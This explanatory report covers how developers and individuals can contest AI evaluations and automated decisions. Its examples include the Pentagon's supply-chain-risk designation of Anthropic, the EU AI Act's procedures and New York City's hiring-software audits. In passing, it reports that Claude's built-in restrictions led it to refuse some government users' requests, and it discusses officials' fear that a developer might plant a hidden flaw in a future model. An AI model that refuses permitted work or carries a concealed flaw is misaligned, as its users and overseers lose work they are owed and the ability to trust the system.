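ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and they involve more judgment. An EU regulation that has applied since July 2026 requires providers to notify a company at least two full working days before they first issue its rating, again so that it can report factual errors. Correcting facts will resolve only some disagreements over ratings. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six providers and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ratings. More than half of the disagreement arose because the providers measured the same quality differently, for example by judging a company's treatment of workers from staff turnover or from lawsuits.

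Competent evaluators can disagree about an AI model, so a right of reply should let the developer put its view on record without requiring the evaluator to accept it.

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, has some figures on how often such challenges succeed. It has given schools five working days to comment on a draft report, and they can also make a formal complaint. Ofsted said in 2023 that about 2.5% of its inspections led to a formal complaint, and it upholds only a minority of them. The low complaint rate could mean that the reports are accurate, or that headteachers don't expect Ofsted to rule against its own inspectors. The figures also leave out the small corrections that inspectors make to drafts, which are probably the most useful result. AI evaluators could do better by publishing how many corrections developers asked for, how many the evaluators accepted, and how many changed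 a score or a conclusion.

### A reply without a veto

The best time to consult a developer is before anyone knows the results. At that stage it can't tell which objections will help it, so its advice on setting up the model is more likely to be honest. A recent experiment shows that early consultation is possible even when both sides have secrets. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure part of a computer system, using code that both parties had approved in advance. Google didn't have to reveal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the institute kept its questions confidential.

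After the test, a fair procedure could work like this:

1. The evaluator sends the developer a draft with the version tested, the settings and enough of the transcripts to check the main findings. It can replace secret questions with similar examples.
2. The developer has a fixed period, perhaps five working days, to report factual errors and confidential material. If it doesn't answer, the evaluator publishes anyway.
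3. The evaluator decides which corrections to accept. If the two sides disagree over whether something is confidential, an independent person decides.
4. The published report includes the developer's reply, a list of substantive changes and a note wherever a redaction hides something important.
5. If either side withdraws before publication, the evaluator announces that the evaluation started and ended early.

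The fifth rule would prevent silent withdrawals, but some developers might then refuse to begin an evaluation. As a further concession, an evaluator could let them withdraw freely until testing starts.

Confidentiality is the hardest part to police, because almost any embarrassing fact about a new model can also be a trade secret. METR's redaction statements are a sensible compromise, because in them METR says whether it thinks the missing material was important, even when it can't reveal what the material was. But METR decides what counts as important, and it has admitted that its bar for resisting redactions is fairly high.

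Some findings should wait longer than five days. If an evaluator discovers a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon, publishing the method before the developer has fixed the weakness could endanger people. Security researchers have long handled this problem by giving companies a deadline, often 90 days, before publishing the details of a flaw. The evaluator can still report straight away that a serious weakness exists. But if people are already using a dangerous model, the developer shouldn't be able to delay a warning by asking for time to comment.

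These rules suit reports that inform the public. A government finding that can take a model off the market needs a fuller hearing.

### Who else should see the evaluation?

Small developers need the draft more than large ones do. OpenAI can assign engineers and lawyers to a report within hours. In the earlier example, a laboratory rated a small company's model dangerous after testing an outdated version. That company might have only one engineer who understands the test, and losing two customers could ruin it. It should get a few more days to respond, and if it can't afford to repeat the test, the evaluator should pay to rerun the disputed part.

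Deployers usually don't need to see a draft. Too many people would have it, and some would act on findings that later turn out to be wrong. Early access could also give them an unfair advantage in trading shares, since some developers, such as Z.ai, are publicly traded. EU law treats an unpublished credit rating as inside information for this reason. A deployer should see the draft only if the evaluator tested its product, because the deployer may have added filters or instructions that the developer doesn't know about.

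Once the report is published, a deployer mainly needs to know whether the findings apply to its own system. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state what they were trying to find out and what kind of use they had in mind. A hospital, for example, shouldn't use a test of how expert hackers might misuse a model to judge whether nurses can trust the model's summaries.

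Not all details of an evaluation can be made public. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three levels of disclosure. The public would get the general methods, key findings and limitations. Trusted networks would also get the detailed analysis and the full description of the threat, while specific weaknesses and private datasets would stay private. These limits are reasonable for biology, where details can help an attacker, but they would be much harder to justify for a test of bias in hiring software.

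Confidentiality during a developer's review can delay useful input from other experts. For the months that the four companies were reviewing their information for METR's risk report, only a very small group at METR could discuss it. When the group could talk to other researchers, many new considerations came up. An evaluator should therefore show a draft to a few independent experts at the same time as the developer, so that the company's comments aren't the only ones it hears.

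Members of the public can't usefully comment on most evaluations before publication, but some have evidence that the evaluator lacks. If a laboratory concludes that a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly, people over 50 whom the tool has repeatedly ranked near the bottom could supply their applications and scores. They need a way to submit this evidence after publication, and the evaluator needs to publish a correction if it shows that the conclusion was wrong.

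People assessed by an AI system also need to connect the evaluation report to their own case. In Colorado, a rejected applicant will soon be able to learn which version of which system assessed her. If evaluators list the exact versions they test, she could check whether anyone has found a fault in hers. She would then have a much better reason to ask for a review than her own suspicion that the score was wrong.

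## How can a firm challenge a government finding that its AI is a risk?

A firm can usually reply to the agency, ask it to reconsider and go to court, but the government may be allowed to act before it hears the firm's response. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A court in California struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. In the EU, a developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the European Commission restricts its model. Government findings have legal force, unlike the evaluations that METR and similar groups publish, so a mistake can shut a firm out of a market.

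### How the dispute began

US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it publicly refused the day before.

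On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced on social media that he was ordering the designation, and that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He added, "This decision is final." The formal paperwork followed the next week.

How the government should decide that a product is a risk is a separate question from whether an AI company should be able to rule out military uses. Someone can agree with the Pentagon's insistence on all lawful uses and still think it should have shown Anthropic its evidence before designating it a supply risk. A fair hearing would not have settled the contract dispute. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).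 The designation also kept Claude out of other companies' defence contracts.

### Two statutes and what Anthropic received

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces and section 4713 of the laws on public contracts. The two sections sound alike but treat the company differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information technology product |
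| Required written finding | Exclusion is necessary and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice and reply | The statute requires neither | Both before the finding, or as soon as practicable afterwards if national security is urgent |
| Other safeguards | Consultation with officials, an intelligence official's risk assessment, an explanation to Congress | The finding must specify the kinds of action it allows |
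| Court | Federal district court | Only the appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of notice |

Anthropic received a letter under section 3252 on 4 March that stated the Pentagon's conclusions and allowed 30 days to appeal, but the exclusion took effect immediately. Anthropic learned the factual basis for those conclusions only after it sued on 9 March. It also received a notice under section 4713 on 4 March, but Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that the determination itself arrived on 19 March.

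The Pentagon reconsidered the section 4713 designation and upheld it in early June. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that Anthropic complained the government should have told it sooner. By then the two sides had argued the case in court.

### A mistake that a reply could have corrected

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

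Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it, according to undisputed evidence described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. The assumption that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model was an input error, like the wrong debt-to-income ratio in Aisha's mortgage file, and a short letter from Anthropic's engineers could have exposed it.

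In court the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly plant a flaw in a future model. That is much harder to refute, because passing a test today doesn't prove that next year's model will be safe. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. In its view, Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

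At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon would still worry about an unpredictable model even if Anthropic could not switch it off.

A government can reasonably distrust an AI system, since even careful tests may miss a hidden flaw. But the company can only answer the facts that are supposed to justify the distrust, so it has to know what they are.

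### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the two announcements on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The Pentagon may still choose another supplier, but she held that the government had broken the law in three ways.

First, the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it said something the First Amendment protects, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

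Lin found direct evidence of the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" towards its risk level. The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms alone would have justified the designation. Lin disagreed, because the Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for years, had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance and had raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. The day after the formal finding, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

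Second, the government had denied Anthropic due process. Courts weigh the interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's reasons for not providing them. Anthropic stood to lose its reputation and its right to compete for federal work. The error about remote control showed that letting Anthropic reply beforehand would have helped. The government did not show that an emergency prevented it from asking for a reply. It also showed no need for secrecy, since it later filed the whole record publicly.

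Lin relied partly on a ruling made nine days earlier by the appeals court in Washington. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company". The court held that, unless there is a specific need for urgency, the government must take three steps before listing a company: notify it, disclose the unclassified material it plans to rely on, and allow a written rebuttal. But the court left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered, so a firm can prove that the procedure was unfair and still remain listed.

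Third, the designation broke the statute. Lin read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon also skipped its own safeguards. Its letters to Congress didn't discuss milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence official named in the rules. The government argued that these errors were harmless, but Lin replied that Hegseth might have decided differently with better information.

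She also set aside Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in statute. The formal designation was narrower. The government told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

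The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeal, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the Pentagon's problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that if a supplier controls lawful military uses of its product, the military can't be sure the product will work when needed. This is a good argument for changing suppliers, but a weaker one for doing so without a hearing, because the Pentagon had known about the restrictions for years.

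### The appeals court ruling and the dissent

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its finding. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

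Lin had interpreted similar incidents differently. When Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The only evidence Lin found about the military operation was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude, and that the company's chief executive then told the Pentagon he had no objection.

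The two courts also applied statutes with different wording. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while section 4713 refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" as "control skilfully", which requires no bad motive. It held that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

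Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She argued that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it can enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her reading seems a better fit for a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority's reading also makes the finding much harder to contest, because a company can't defend itself by showing that it acted openly and in good faith.

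On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair chance to respond. The statute allows the response to come after the decision in an emergency. But a reply is less useful at that point, particularly when the person who must consider it has already announced that the decision is final. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI.

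On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and excuses him from giving the prior notice that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the court seems not to have decided since.

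The section 4713 designation has therefore applied for nine months. In April the appeals court refused to suspend it during the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. It could afford to keep litigating, but a small developer that depended on defence customers might have gone bankrupt before the first ruling.

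### What a developer can do under the EU's AI Act

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether it complies, if the developer's documents don't show this, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It must give reasons and a deadline for any such demand, and may discuss the developer's own tests with the developer beforehand.

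Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. These requests are binding in practice, because a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer's main protection is Article 94, which borrows from the EU's rules on unsafe products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. Before acting, it must give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Section 4713 has a similar emergency exception, though the Pentagon took three months to reconsider Anthropic's designation.

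A developer can also offer to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts, it can make the promise binding and close the matter. For example, a company whose model gives dangerous answers about viruses might agree to add stronger filters so it can keep selling the model.

The Act is less clear about how much the Commission must prove. It can order measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". But restricting or withdrawing a model need only be "necessary and appropriate", which is a vaguer test even though withdrawal is the harshest measure. The EU's general rule against disproportionate measures should fill some of the gap. The Act also doesn't expressly entitle the developer to the test questions or raw results, so the developer would have to rely on the general right to see its own file, which is subject to confidentiality.

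The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission itself designates a model as posing systemic risk, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer that thinks the original decision was wrong has to go to court instead.

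A developer normally has about two months to challenge a European Commission decision in court. Suing doesn't suspend the decision, although the court can suspend it in urgent cases. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. If the developer challenges the fine, the court can cancel it or change the amount.

### Two American proposals

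In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. A developer could not release an advanced model without taking part and handing over what the department asked for, including the model's weights. Breaking the rule would cost at least $1 million a day.

This bill would keep a model off the market if its developer failed to cooperate, but not because of a bad test result alone. As introduced, the bill seems to have no procedure for disputing test results or an excessive request for information. A developer that objected to handing over its model's weights would have to keep the model off the market during the dispute.

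Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could instead block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a part that overrides some state laws.

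| Regime | Who must show what | Who decides | Use of the model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | Pentagon: exclusion is necessary and nothing milder is available | Defense Secretary, then a district court | Excluded at once unless a court steps in |
| Section 4713 | The same | Defense Secretary, then the appeals court | Allowed during the reply, except in an emergency |
| EU AI Act | Commission: the measure is necessary and appropriate | Commission, then the EU courts | Allowed for at least ten working days, except in an emergency |
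| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developer: it has taken part and supplied the information | Energy Department | No release until it complies |
| Anthropic's draft | Government: an imminent catastrophic risk | A court | Presumably allowed until the court rules |

Anthropic's draft would protect developers well against a weak finding like the one in Michael's memo. Anthropic has an interest in this protection because the government has already excluded it. But "imminent" is a demanding standard. An evaluator might show that a model gives real help with a biological weapon without knowing whether anyone plans to build one. If the government has to wait for evidence of a plot, it may act too late, particularly if people can download the model and keep their own copies.

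### When should a restriction wait for a reply?

A prior hearing is costly if the finding is right, because people keep using a dangerous model in the meantime. It is valuable if the finding is wrong and the developer can show why. Let q be the chance that the finding is right, D the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model in use, and t the length of the hearing in days. Let L be the daily loss from wrongly restricting a safe model, T the number of days such a restriction would otherwise last, and r the chance that the hearing would expose the mistake. If a hearing never overturns a correct finding, the government should listen first when

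(1 − q)rLT > qDt.

Suppose the government is right 90% of the time, a hearing takes ten days and catches half the mistakes, and a wrongful restriction would last 180 days. The left side is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 180 × L, or 9L, and the right side is 0.9 × 10 × D, or 9D. Even at 90% accuracy, the hearing should come first unless a dangerous model does more harm per day than a wrongful restriction.

If a model could help thousands of strangers make a biological weapon, the expected harm of leaving it unrestricted for ten more days could far exceed any company's losses. The government should then restrict the model immediately, or at least have the developer switch off the dangerous function, and hold the hearing within days.

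Anthropic's case looks different because the Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. If the Pentagon could safely use Claude until September, it could probably have waited ten days for a reply in March, although it had some reason to start early because replacing a supplier takes time.

The government also has to make a specific claim. If it says only that it distrusts a company, or keeps all its evidence secret, r in the formula is close to zero, and a hearing adds delay without catching mistakes. Engineers can check a specific claim, such as that Anthropic can switch off Claude during an operation.

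Congress could combine the strengths of these approaches by letting an agency that makes such a claim in writing restrict a model immediately for two weeks. To extend the restriction, the agency would have to convince a judge, with the developer present, that the danger was serious and that nothing milder would work. It would not have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. If the agency missed the deadline, the restriction would end.

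## Would audits and regulators protect people better than individual rights?

An audit can find a fault that no individual could see, such as a hiring tool that favours men, and fixing it helps people who never complained. But audits leave one-off mistakes in place, so people still need to see their own files, where they can spot false information that an auditor would miss. Audits also achieve little if nobody checks them. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. The city reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but when state auditors reviewed the same audits, they found at least 17.

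### The case for individual rights

The main American test of how much procedure the government owes someone comes from a dispute over disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency decided from medical reports that George Eldridge, who had received benefits since 1968, was no longer disabled. He replied in writing that he had arthritis of the spine, not just a strained back, but his payments stopped. He sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

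Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three things for courts to weigh:

1. what the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how far more procedure would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure

Eldridge lost. He would get back pay if he won a later hearing, although a decision could take more than a year. The Court thought written medical reports were fairly reliable and hearings for everyone would be expensive. Justice Powell wrote that procedure should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". In dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and were sleeping in one bed.

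The two sides also argued over reversal rates. One cited 58.6% for decisions appealed to a hearing, and the other cited 3.3% for all decisions. Powell gave these figures limited weight, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process binds only governments, but the three questions make sense for a private lender too. Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her, could lose a house. She would spot the mistake as soon as she saw her file, and showing it to her would cost the bank little. Access and correction pass the test easily, but a live hearing for each of 5,000 job applicants would not. Even the procedure that the Court found sufficient for Eldridge included a summary of the evidence, access to the file and a chance to reply before the decision, which is more than most people scored by AI get.

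Kaminski and Urban want a right to contest AI decisions in addition to the system-wide regulation that most American proposals focus on. They distinguish rights that promise only a procedure from rights that settle what the person is entitled to. American credit card law sets the entitlement by capping a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50, so someone whose card was stolen knows what she has to show and what she will get. A similar rule for AI scores might forbid lenders to count debts they can't document.

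An audit can't replace the right to see and contest a score. A hospital model that is right 95% of the time might pass any reasonable audit and still be wrong about Yaojun, because only he or his doctor would know to mention his blood disorder. An audit also doesn't give him what Powell called the essence of due process, "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it".

### What one person can't see

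The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation puts the burden on individuals, most of whom lack the time and expertise to use it. A person also can't tell from her own file whether a model is biased or useless.

Suppose a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A rejected woman knows only her own result, and 50 men were rejected too. Even all 200 records wouldn't show whether the tool is biased, because a tool that treated men and women equally would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With 400 men and 400 women, the same percentage gap would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. Someone with access to everybody's records could therefore find bias that no single applicant could detect.

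The cost of investigating creates a similar problem. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argues that the *Mathews* test is badly suited to automated systems, because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost while the benefit is spread over many decisions. Let F be the cost of the investigation, n the number of people scored, p the share whom a hidden fault harms, and L the loss to each of them. The investigation is worth paying for if

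npL > F.

If an expert charges $200,000 to find a fault that wrongly costs 2% of applicants $1,000 each, the investigation is worth only $20 to an applicant who doesn't know whether the fault affects her. If the system scores 100,000 people, the investigation is worth $2 million to them as a group. A court that looked at one applicant's case alone would refuse to order it, even though the group would gain ten times what it cost.

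Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that scattered individuals can use a legal right to offset the power of governments and large companies, and suggests they may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard". He tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, under which the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the industry's common standards.

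A duty of accuracy would have to require scores to separate risky borrowers from safe ones, as well as to be calibrated. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 25% of the people given a 25% risk of default do default. If 5% of all borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish one borrower from another.

### Who disputes

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* also favours mandatory audits over individual lawsuits. It uses the example of families unhappy with a predicted exam grade, and argues that richer and more sophisticated families would be more likely to appeal. If so, the remaining mistakes would fall mostly on disadvantaged people.

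Credit disputes don't fit this prediction very well. A 2021 CFPB study of car loans, student loans and credit cards opened between 2012 and 2019 found that disputes were far more likely to appear on the credit reports of younger people, people with low scores and people in mostly Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods. For nearly every type of credit, people in majority-Black areas were more than twice as likely to have a dispute on their report, according to RegReport's *Credit report disputes ‘much more likely’ for Black/Hispanic neighborhood residents, younger consumers* (2021).

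The bureaus' trade association, the CDIA, called the study misleading and pointed out that credit reports don't record race. The lack of race data doesn't undermine the finding, because the CFPB compared neighbourhoods.

A higher dispute rate could reflect more mistakes. In the FTC's 2012 study, errors that changed a credit score were also about twice as common among Black participants as among white ones. If both figures hold generally, the two groups may be about equally likely to dispute a given error. Credit repair firms may also find more customers in areas where people have low scores. The study of dispute rates counted disputes, not their outcomes, so it can't show whether people in these areas were as likely to win.

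Still, disadvantaged people seem to use a right that is free and widely known, but they may be much less able to use one that requires a lawyer or a statistician.

### Scores that are worse for some groups

Some people get unreliable scores because their files contain too little information, even if every entry is true. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) examined how well a widely used credit score predicted default for different groups of mortgage applicants, using TransUnion's records on 50 million Americans linked to data on property, income and ethnicity.

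To include rejected applicants, Blattner and Nelson checked whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on another loan within two years of applying. They measured accuracy by the chance that the score ranked a randomly chosen person who repaid above a randomly chosen person who defaulted, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. By this measure, the score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

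Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight in the training data did much to narrow the gap in accuracy. About half the gap came from differences in what people's credit files contained. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted, perhaps because less stable incomes made their first default harder to predict.

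In a simulation of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for every group cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. The exact figure is uncertain because the simulation rests on many assumptions about how lenders behave. But the result suggests that correcting false entries would leave a large problem in place, because scores would still be less precise for some groups. The problem also sustains itself, since people who are refused credit build less of the credit history that later scores rely on.

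A borrower with little credit history has nothing in her file to dispute. An auditor could discover that scores for her group are unreliable, but ordering the lender to build a better model from the same data would barely help. She could improve her own chances by sending in rent receipts, if the lender had to consider them. A regulator could get landlords to report every tenant's rent payments, which would also help people who never thought of sending receipts. But it would also add missed rent to their files.

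### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known attempt to regulate hiring software through audits. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to reach any particular figure.

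The impact ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks good workers. A tool that chose applicants at random would be useless, but its ratios would be close to 1.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. In 83%, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

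Missing data can make a ratio almost meaningless. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women, the tool scored 60 applicants of unknown sex. If all 60 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 160 (25%) if the tool rejected them all and 100 out of 160 (62.5%) if it selected them all. With the men's rate at 50%, the true ratio for women could be from 0.5 to 1.25. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the applicants of unknown sex are unlikely to all belong to one group.

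The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers, so an applicant may be unable to tell whether an audit covers the company that rejected her. When there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, and in at least one audit the scores came from a random number generator.

Researchers found 14 published audits among 267 employers, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Some employers that published nothing may not use software that the law covers, but employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The researchers suspected that lawyers were advising companies to keep bad results private, because breaking the law seemed less risky than publishing evidence of discrimination.

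The city did little to stop this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. When the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, it found one problem where the state found at least 17. It had not followed its own procedures or consulted the city's technology experts.

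Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their firm conducts audits under the law, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. They report that the city fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better complaint handling and closer checks of published audits. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations, but the lack of evidence is not very reassuring because most of the test complaints never reached the department responsible.

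The law thus came to depend on complaints from individuals, though it was meant to spare them the work of finding bias. The city has also been slow to fix its own use of AI. In August 2026 the comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

None of this research measured whether the law made hiring fairer or more accurate. Better evidence comes from tests of face analysis software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of three companies' tools for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The tools were wrong about darker-skinned women 21% to 35% of the time. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test the following year, the three companies' error rates for this group had fallen to between 2% and 17%. Two companies that had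 not been in the first test had error rates of 23% and 31%.

The test named the companies, and anyone could see whether their answers were right. Employers can't check a hiring tool as easily, because they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

### Accuracy duties, bans and group cases

Lawmakers could require accuracy directly. American credit bureaus must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", but errors were still common when the FTC counted them in 2012. Such a duty does little unless someone keeps measuring errors. The EU's AI Act won't require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well that requirement works.

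Banning a system removes its errors, but the replacement may make more. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to public pressure and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer. Huq thinks machine decisions are unsuitable where there is too little past data or nothing definite to predict, which seems a sensible basis for a ban. The EU has prohibited most software that claims to read workers' emotions since February 2025, and a score for an applicant's inferred attitude might deserve the same treatment.

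Individual cases can end without changing the system. Leslie (2024), in *AI and automation*, describes this problem in Britain, where public bodies often settle a person's complaint before it reaches court and keep using a system that may be unlawful. Many people are also reluctant to sue a body they depend on for things like benefits or a visa.

The same thing happened in Australia under a scheme known as Robodebt. From 2015 the government averaged people's annual income over the year and demanded repayment of benefits from those who appeared to have earned too much, much as Michigan's MiDAS did. From 2017 some tribunal members ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against those rulings, which were not published, and kept using the method. When one woman sued in 2019, it reduced her debt to zero. It conceded that such a debt was unlawful only after a second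 test case that year. In 2020 it agreed to refund more than A$700 million, including to people who had never complained.

Robodebt is good evidence for letting people sue or complain as a group, and for publishing the results of individual cases. It also shows that redress can be slow, since most people waited years for a refund. In the United States, arbitration agreements can stop customers and workers from suing as a group.

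Published outcomes help outsiders decide which companies to investigate. ProPublica used them to spot the fall in relief at Experian, and they also show which Medicare insurers reverse most appealed refusals. No study seems to have tested whether publishing such figures makes companies more accurate.

### What disputes can tell auditors

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) argues that contesting individual decisions helps uncover errors in the whole system. This is particularly true of rare faults. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 people, ten of them because its software merged each person's file with a twin's. An auditor who checks 1,000 refusals at random has about a 90% chance of missing all ten. But if three of the ten complain that their file contains a twin's debts, someone who reads the complaints together should notice the fault.

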